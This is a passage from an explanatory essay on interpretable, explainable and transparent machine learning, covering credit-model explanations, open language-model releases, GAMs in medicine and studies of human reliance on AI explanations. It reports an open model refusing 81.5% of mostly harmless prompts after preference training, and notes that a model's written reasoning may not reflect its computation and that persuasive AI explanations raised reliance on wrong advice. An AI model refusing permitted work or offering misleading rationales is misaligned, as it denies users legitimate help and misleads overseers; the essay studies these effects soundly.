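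The lender wants the added conditions to reveal as little as possible. If 1,000 people in its data have incomes under 5K and 60 of them are aged 20 or under, adding the age condition means the explanation reveals the decision for 60 people instead of 1,000. Faithful Defense looks for the added conditions, up to a fixed number, that leave the fewest people in the data matching the explanation. This is equivalent to the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to cover as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. Here each added condition "covers" the people it excludes.

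Maximum coverage is hard to solve exactly in general. One version of Faithful Defense uses a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining people. This method always excludes at least about 63% as many people as the best possible set of conditions, and it usually took less than a tenth of a second. A second version uses an optimisation program to find the exact answer, and a third also fills any unused places with random conditions. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the lender repeats it, which reveals nothing more.

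Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with between 480 and 10,459 records, allowing an attacker 2,000 queries. The attacker used one of three strategies:

- submitting random applications that no earlier explanation covered;
- using active learning, which picks the queries likely to be most informative;
- taking an earlier application and moving an important feature just past the limit given in its explanation.

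They compared six kinds of explanation: the three versions of Faithful Defense, the matching rule by itself, the rule with random conditions added, and LIME. On every dataset and against every strategy, Faithful Defense revealed the decisions for a smaller share of refused applicants than the plain rule or the randomly padded one. On the two larger datasets, attackers also usually needed more queries to build a good copy, and in some cases they did hardly better with the explanations than without any. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset. LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better after about 1,000 queries, because an attacker can build true explanations directly into the copy but cannot rely on LIME's that way. No version of Faithful Defense stops an attacker who can make enough queries.

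The researchers also tested whether the explanations were true of the model. When they predicted decisions from LIME's explanations alone, they wrongly predicted refusal for 19.78% of the approved applicants in the largest dataset and 3.33% in the smallest. The other five methods made no such errors. This follows from the definition, since anyone who fits a rule with added conditions must also fit the rule. The researchers left out Shapley values because these do not show how a model combines its variables, which is the difficulty with models A and B.

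An explanation can pass this test and still mislead an applicant about what would change the decision. If the 20-year-old with an income of 4K is told "income under 5K and age at most 20", she might reasonably decide to wait until she turns 21 and reapply. She would then no longer fit the explanation, but she would still fit the rule, so the lender would refuse her again. The main experiments allowed three added conditions, so she could be given four conditions for a rule that has only one, and only that one would be worth changing. Splitting the rule in two does not help her either, because turning 21 would move her from one rule for refusal to the other.

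Two of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine would miss the problem. Sufficiency checks whether the decision stays the same when only the features named in an explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness checks whether it changes when all of those features are removed. If no other rule applies, the explanation "income under 5K and age at most 20" does as well on both measures as "income under 5K". Changing only her age would show that it made no difference.

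Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal. From this she could learn that she might still be refused if she no longer met the stated conditions, but not that her age was irrelevant. They write in an appendix that Faithful Defense does not aim to provide recourse, meaning advice on how to obtain a different decision. Such advice would reveal which features the model uses, and the method is designed to hide them. They also argue that the law requires an explanation but not recourse. Yet in their discussion they list improving one's situation among the benefits of the explanations, and it is hard to see how an applicant could do that reliably without knowing which conditions count.

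If she suspects age discrimination and appeals, she may also waste effort challenging an age condition that the lender added to protect its model. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the reasons given for a credit refusal in the United States must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision, and an added condition on age fits poorly with that requirement. The method therefore seems better suited to showing that a refusal followed a real rule than to helping the applicant respond to it.

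### Transparent but not interpretable

Large language models are the opposite case, because some developers publish far more about them than anyone can use to understand how they work. Published weights are only part of what a developer can disclose. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else met an average of 5.19 criteria, and none gave access to the training code. The 14 that also included substantial code and data met an average of 16.07. Part of this gap results from the method, since access to code and data determined both the grouping and some of the scores.

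Few developers go that far. Stanford HAI reports that in an openness index from the firm Artificial Analysis, only two of the leading models listed, K2 Think and Olmo 3, scored any points for disclosure of pretraining data. A fully open model is still the better test of whether disclosure brings understanding, because secrecy can't explain whatever remains unclear about it.

Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss public research institutions, meets one demand and fails another. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the developers describe releasing the weights, the training data, the training and testing code, copies of the models saved at intermediate stages, and the charter of principles that guided the models' behaviour. But their tests measure how often the models fail, not why, and they write that they "do not claim to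 understand the internal behavior of the released models."

One of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, although some of its prompts should be refused. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after an early stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% at the end. Because the team published a copy of the model from each stage, anyone can trace most of the rise to the stage that trained it on preferred and rejected answers. The copies do not show what that training changed inside the network, or how the finished model classifies a particular request as dangerous.

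Open data leaves similar gaps. In some languages, the models occasionally name another company as their maker. Xu and colleagues think this plausibly comes from web data that includes text generated by other models, but they do not trace the error to particular documents.

Disclosure has helped researchers learn something about how these models work internally. The team opened a public platform for interpretability studies, including those that fail. In one study, researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal signals, to detect when the smaller model was making things up. The probes failed at first because the signals grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers, but worked well once the researchers corrected for this. Other probes detected when the model was about to start repeating itself. A third study found that translation into Galician and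 Afrikaans relied on the model's internal representations of related, more widely used languages. Each finding concerns a single behaviour, and together they are far from enough to let a person follow how the model arrives at an answer.

The release also does not explain particular outputs. Apertus 1.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that text may not reflect the underlying computation. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model, with 16 billion parameters, released with its training code, data mixtures and copies from every major stage. These materials do not turn its parameters into a readable rule either.

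Even publishing everything can fall short as disclosure. All 14 of the more open releases that Islam and Zaman examined provided their training code and enough information about their data for others to reproduce it, but none met the criterion for stating which languages the data contained and in what proportions. An expert with enough computing power could work out those proportions from the data, but a sentence in the documentation would be more useful to a member of the public who wants to know how much Romansh a model was trained on.

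The opacity may not be permanent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training language models so that the attributions for their outputs correctly predict what happens when someone alters the input.

The table sets out which demands each of the three cases meets.

| Case | Interpretable | Explainable | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complex, secret credit model with a SHAP chart for every refusal | No | Yes, but the chart does not show which changes would win approval | No |
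| A secret decision set protected by Faithful Defense | Yes, to the lender's staff | Partly: the true reason appears among conditions that made no difference | No |
| Apertus 1.5 | No | Not through anything in the release | Yes |

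## Should models be interpretable by design?

A lender can avoid misleading SHAP charts by using an inherently interpretable model. Whether lenders, hospitals and courts should have to use such models depends on how much accuracy they would lose and whether thorough testing could replace understanding how a model works.

### Reading a generalised additive model

Rule lists are easy to read but crude. A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It has a separate curve for each input, reads a score off each curve, and adds up the scores:

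log-odds of the outcome = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a generalized additive model (GAM), the curve for age can stay flat until 50 and then climb, whereas in a linear model every curve must be a straight line. The GAM's score for age never depends on the patient's other details, so one graph shows everything the model does with age.

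The best-known example is the pneumonia research in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Researchers noticed the asthma pattern in a less accurate rule-based system, trained on the same data, because they could read its rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked doctors about the asthma rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real because asthma patients received extra care.

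The team knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

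For *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They trained a GA2M, a GAM with pairwise interactions. It has 46 graphs, one per feature, and 10 heat maps, each showing how two features act together. Training fits the single-feature graphs first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining error and keeps the best few.

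A doctor could read the model as follows:

1. Start from the baseline. About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2.
2. Find the patient's value on each graph and read off the score. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1.
3. Add the scores to the baseline. If nothing else about this patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85.
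4. Convert the total to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The result is about 30%, compared with 14% for the same patient without the fever.

The graphs also reveal faults. Asthma has a negative score, as it did in the 1990s models, and an expert can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Researchers on the original study had not noticed this, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered all normal rates as zero.

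A doctor who reads the pneumonia GAM learns exactly what it computes, but should not treat its curves as facts about pneumonia. In the model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a possible reason for the first jump, but they can't rule out a quirk of the model. They warn that the graphs rest on correlations and would change if the model were retrained with features added or removed. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting GAMs led to different insights.

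### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should make high-stakes decisions with a black box and a separate explanation when they could use an interpretable model. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any explanation that cannot replace it must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a defendant cannot know whether it is wrong in hers.

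One reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A lender may be exactly right when it tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin answers that incomplete explanations often leave out what people need. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but don't show how the classifier used them. For one photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

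Black boxes also make it hard for people to combine a model's output with what they know. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. It also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

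A model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin thinks people could probably interpret COMPAS if its owner published it, so it is an imperfect example of an incomprehensible model. But the comparison shows that a court can accept secrecy and a long questionnaire without gaining accuracy.

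Rudin suggests two possible mandates. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would not apply to a black box that is slightly more accurate, so someone would still have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of understanding. Under the reporting rule, they would at least know how large the difference was.

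Critics of such requirements raise several practical objections.

**Interpretable models are harder to build.** To find a good rule list, an algorithm can minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible rule lists to check one by one. Rudin replies that a specialised algorithm found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute, and that in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. Leblanc is less optimistic about the tools and still counts CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, as state of the art. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

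**Companies profit from secrecy.** Few customers would pay for each prediction from a three-rule model. Rudin concedes this and sees only policy solutions, such as paying developers a lump sum for models they then release. Zhong and colleagues propose that a company could also keep a readable model secret and give limited but true reasons.

One objection to interpretable models is that people will game a model they can understand. Rudin answers that improving a well-designed credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. This is convincing for a feature like debt, but less so for one that merely correlates with repayment, since an applicant could change it without becoming more likely to repay.

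**A readable model can still be unfair.** Leblanc points out that an apparently harmless feature can carry information about a sensitive one. A reader can see how much weight a model gives to postcode, but needs statistics to find out whether postcode is a proxy for race. Rudin claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, which is compatible with Leblanc's point.

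### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Rudin also offers a reason to expect that simple models can often match complex ones. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a given class that satisfies

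L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is a chosen tolerance. If the best credit model is wrong about 20% of past borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer.

If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Semenova and colleagues make the argument more precise by assuming that simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. If the set includes a complicated model and everything sufficiently similar to it, one of those similar models is likely to be simple, and it is accurate because it belongs to the set.

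*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why many models might perform about as well as the best one. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one of them loses a job. Complex models fit this noise in the old data, so they perform worse on new data. Analysts respond by limiting themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are about as good as the best.

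Semenova and colleagues looked for this pattern in 52 datasets. As they allowed deeper decision trees or more complicated formulas, the error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of all the models allowed. Where the Rashomon set was large, most learning methods performed similarly and accurate simple models existed. A lender can therefore run an easy test by trying several standard methods on its data. If they do about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

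In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses credit scoring as evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. Breiman thought that accuracy usually required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, replied to him that models with 27 to 36 characteristics had all performed equally well. Hoadley's scorecard also did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data.

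The argument makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists but does not guarantee it. If a complicated function determines the outcomes without any noise, there may be no simple model that approximates it well. Even when one exists, it can be hard to find.

The Rashomon effect also creates a difficulty for people who receive explanations, because several simple models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant. A lender could truthfully tell her that its model rejected her because of her short credit history, even though an equally accurate model would have approved her. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but the applicant may reasonably think the choice of model decided her case.

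### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with two black boxes, random forests and boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees. The table gives each model's AUC. For the pneumonia data, this is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

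| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. However, the largest gap in the 1990s project was on a different pneumonia dataset, where a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, and Caruana and colleagues did not test a GA2M on it. The readmission model is also hard to call readable, because it has more than 4,000 terms. To show how to use it, the researchers listed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

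More recent comparisons also find little or no loss of accuracy on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of GAMs, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their results as strong evidence against a trade-off. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) judges the explainable boosting machine, a popular form of GA2M, competitive with random forests and boosted trees on standard datasets such as those for income prediction and heart disease. The statistician David Hand had earlier found that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones (cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, 2020).

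Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were usually the most accurate at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting a yes or no, as in lending. A study that represents interpretable models by a single linear regression may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using them, a mistake Rudin thinks Breiman made.

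Black-box models have also improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard for tabular data with 16 models and 51 datasets. Neural networks matched or beat boosted trees once the researchers had tuned them and combined several versions. Tabular foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many other tables, did best on small datasets. They take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

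Foundation models now lead the leaderboard, on which a random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. In November 2026, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported ratings of 1998 for LimiX-2-1016, 1971 for Kumo-Tabular and 1904 for its own model, Seldon. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reported a rating of 1676 for their model, which ranked 11th of 99 methods.

These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a 400-point lead means a model should win about 91% of its comparisons. The ratings measure how often one model beats another, but not by how much, so a model that was better by 0.001 AUC on every dataset would earn a huge lead. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that some black boxes are now consistently more accurate than older methods, but weak evidence that the difference is large enough for a lender to notice. Erickson and colleagues included the explainable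 boosting machine and released their results, so researchers can calculate its margin on each dataset. Those margins would be more useful to a regulator than the ranking.

Comparing models on a fixed dataset may also understate the value of a readable one. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records dating back to the 1890s. Algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the records, then correcting them.

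The gap can be large when the outcome depends on three or more features acting together, which a GA2M cannot represent. It is largest for images and language, where Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph, such as a bird's head, with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities. These classifiers are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a reader can see which heads the classifier rates as similar but not what the rating is based on.

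Nobody has built a language model that rivals today's chatbots and whose logic a person can read, though some researchers study the internals of trained networks. A credit scorer would lose little if models were required to be interpretable, but the requirement would effectively ban chatbots.

### Can a record of success replace understanding?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability to serve other aims, such as justified decisions and freedom from discrimination, and can often pursue those aims directly. An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination can examine the training data and compare refusal and repayment rates across groups without understanding how the model works.

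The pneumonia case is difficult for this view. The neural networks performed well on patients whose records the researchers had kept out of training. But hospitals had given the asthma patients in that group the same special care, so predicting a low risk for them counted as a success. Krishnan's supporters could reply that testers can compare the predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. But somebody has to think of asthma first, and the researchers worried about problems that had not occurred to them. A tester could try all 46 features in turn, but there would soon be too many combinations to test.

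Krishnan's position would be stronger if direct tests regularly found the faults that people find by reading interpretable models. Experiments would strengthen Rudin's position if they showed that people with a readable model catch more faults than people with a black box and a good set of tests. The pneumonia story supports Rudin, but it is a single case, and the team found the asthma rule without looking for it.

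The ethicist Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), compares opaque models to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London argues that when causes are poorly understood, being able to verify a result can matter more than being able to explain it.

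Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, advise developers to prefer interpretable models where performance allows. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and gives no explanations, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. On London's view, that hesitation could lead to 13 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. But the example assumes that the tool's 2% error rate will hold for new patients, which is often the point in dispute.

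London's argument fits reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. People trust their eyesight on this basis. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a version for medical AI, in which evidence of reliability includes validation, robustness tests and a history of successful use.

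Grote (2023) objects that claims about a model's performance transfer to new settings much less well than randomised trial results for a drug. A model can depend on local details unrelated to the disease. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. The pneumonia data create a similar risk, because a hospital that recorded normal heart rates as numbers would give the model values that were absent from its training data.

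The comparison with medicines can justify trust in a black box only if there is similar evidence for the model. Researchers would have to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model, not just its accuracy on past records. They would have to do this at hospitals with different equipment and record-keeping, and repeat the work when the model or the treatment changes.

Interpretable models need such trials too. An expert who redraws the asthma graph by hand sets the new risk score by medical judgement. Nobody can check that score against the old records, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

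## Are explanations produced after the fact worth having?

Some black-box models have no interpretable alternative of similar accuracy, and some lenders will keep using black boxes even when an alternative exists. Anyone who wants reasons for such a model's outputs has to rely on post-hoc explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hoped that explanations would help people decide whether to act on a prediction, choose between models and fix faulty ones. Companies also use explanations to justify decisions, customers use them to challenge decisions, and scientists use them to learn about the world, so the standard for a successful explanation depends on its purpose.

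| Purpose | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Debugging | A developer finds a fault in the model |
| Deciding when to rely on a model | A user follows good advice and overrides bad advice |
| Justifying a decision | The person affected learns the real reasons |
| Contesting a decision | The person affected finds a mistake and can challenge it |
| Discovering patterns | A researcher learns something true about the world |

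### How three methods work

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that input. To explain how a classifier labelled a message, a developer would:

1. Break the message into parts a person can recognise, such as words.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with some words removed at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from the words that remain, using only a few words and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
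5. Report the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

The fourth step looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the black box, the sum covers every copy z, and π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the original. If the black box behaves in a very irregular way near the message, no short linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

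Permutation importance describes a whole model instead of one prediction. The developer measures the model's accuracy on a set of past cases, then shuffles one column of the data, such as income, so that each applicant receives somebody else's value. The developer then measures the accuracy again. If it falls from 90% to 82%, the importance of income is eight percentage points. The developer restores the column and repeats the process with the next one.

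To produce a counterfactual explanation, the developer decides which features may change and how to compare changes of different kinds, such as £1,000 less debt and another year of credit history. A program then searches for the smallest change that makes the model approve the loan application. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by submitting the altered application. There may be several good answers, though, and the lender chooses which to mention.

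### Do the methods describe the model correctly?

Early tests of faithfulness focused on saliency maps for image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map should change if the network loses what it has learned. They compared maps before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Most of the others produced similar maps for a handwritten zero whether the network was trained on real or random labels.

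The results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Two methods, ordinary and guided backpropagation, now highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. When a picture contains a single object, the maps may look alike because there is only one shape to highlight. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but it doesn't prove that the method never works.

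Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates by race or gender and still make its explanations look innocuous.

Explanations can also go wrong when everyone is honest. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested what happens when inputs are correlated, as loan amounts and monthly repayments are. Many explanation methods change one input and leave the others alone. Shuffling the loan amounts but not the repayments, for example, creates applicants who borrow a large sum and repay £20 a month. The model's training data contains nobody like them, so its outputs for them may be poor evidence of how it treats real people.

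Cickovic and Serafino created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 in the other, a level the researchers consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the researchers knew which features mattered most. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, and applied four methods to each: SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, and repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

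The rankings agreed almost perfectly when features were independent, but when features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence rose into it.

The test is limited because its benchmark was the formula that generated the data, which a trained model may not follow. If two features are correlated, a random forest might rely on the one with no real influence. An explanation that ranked this feature highly would describe the forest accurately but score badly. This matters less for the linear regression, whose weights should be close to the true ones with so many rows. The results are therefore better evidence against using these methods to learn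 what causes defaults than against using them to describe a model.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features, such as all those about credit behaviour, and reporting one number per group. They consider the versions of SHAP that allow for correlation too computationally intensive and fragile for routine use.

### Finding faults in a model

Post-hoc explanations have the best record in debugging, largely because developers can check what they suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in a newsgroup about atheism from messages in one about Christianity, and it classified about 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on words from the message header, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

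Testing on held-out messages had missed the fault because those messages had the same headers. The pneumonia networks passed their tests for a similar reason, so the newsgroup case is some evidence that explanations can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. The fix is also easy to test by removing the headers and retraining. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts could use LIME to choose the classifier that would work better on new data, and to improve a bad one by changing the features it used.

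In *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, Rozario and Čevora (2023) draw on their experience as consultants. They doubt that explanations help most users, but accept that explanations give developers quick feedback on which features matter.

The newsgroup fault was easy to recognise because the word "Host" has no obvious connection to atheism, but a postcode that stands in for race might look like any other feature of a credit model. Important features also often dropped out of the rankings in the Bank of England test, so a developer who sees nothing odd in an explanation should not conclude that the model is sound.

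### Deciding when to rely on a model

A loan officer needs an explanation to show when the model is wrong, which is more difficult. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments in which people classified cases. People who received an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this gain seems to come from the predictions, because people who also received explanations did better than those given only predictions by just 0.09 standard deviations. At that difference, the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of those given only predictions.

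Even this may overstate the gain, which was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these gaps could easily be due to chance.

A small average effect can also result from larger effects that cancel out. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students to choose the right drug for 15 patients each. The students divided 100 points among five drugs, received advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw medical reasoning for it. The advice was correct about 73% of the time.

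Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The overall effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

If these two effects stayed the same, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. But they would do so by making its advice more persuasive, not by helping students recognise its mistakes. Skilled students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Giving probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, did not protect students from wrong advice. Explanations then lowered their accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when the AI simply named a drug.

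GPT-4o wrote plausible reasons for its advice, but they don't necessarily describe how it reached that advice. A feature attribution might be less persuasive when a model is wrong, especially if it shows the model relying on something absurd. Khanna and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to chatbots.

Other experiments with written explanations found a similar pattern:

- Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Those who saw reasons followed the AI more but made no better decisions than those who saw only its recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the study, explanations led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.
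- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI, to a large extent in cases where it was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came from following correct advice more often.

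Some studies are more encouraging. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make predictions themselves or delegate them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability better, and delegated more often and more effectively. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found cases in which the AI's answer was wrong but the explanation of it led a reader who had also been wrong to the right answer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, though they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

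Feedback may account for some of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that an earlier review had collected. They compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they had both explanations and correct answers, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty around this figure includes zero.

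Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a reliable prediction. This is plausible, but only ten of the studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Learning this way would also be difficult in lending, because an officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

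### People who prefer not to look

Most of these experiments show people the explanation automatically, but at work a loan officer may have to click to see it. In Alex Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers. Roughly 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores but only about 45% chose to see explanations, according to *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the experiment from the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

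In an experiment described in a digest of *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided how to allocate real lending between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI had rated high-risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. When the experiment drew attention to fairness, participants whose pay depended on repayment were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. Chan had planned this replacement in advance, in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

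The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the bonuses were tiny. Professional loan officers have more money at stake but also have legal duties and a supervisor, so the figures may be different for them. Still, the experiment suggests that a lender can't assume its staff read explanations just because its software offers them, particularly if staff pay depends on whether loans are repaid.

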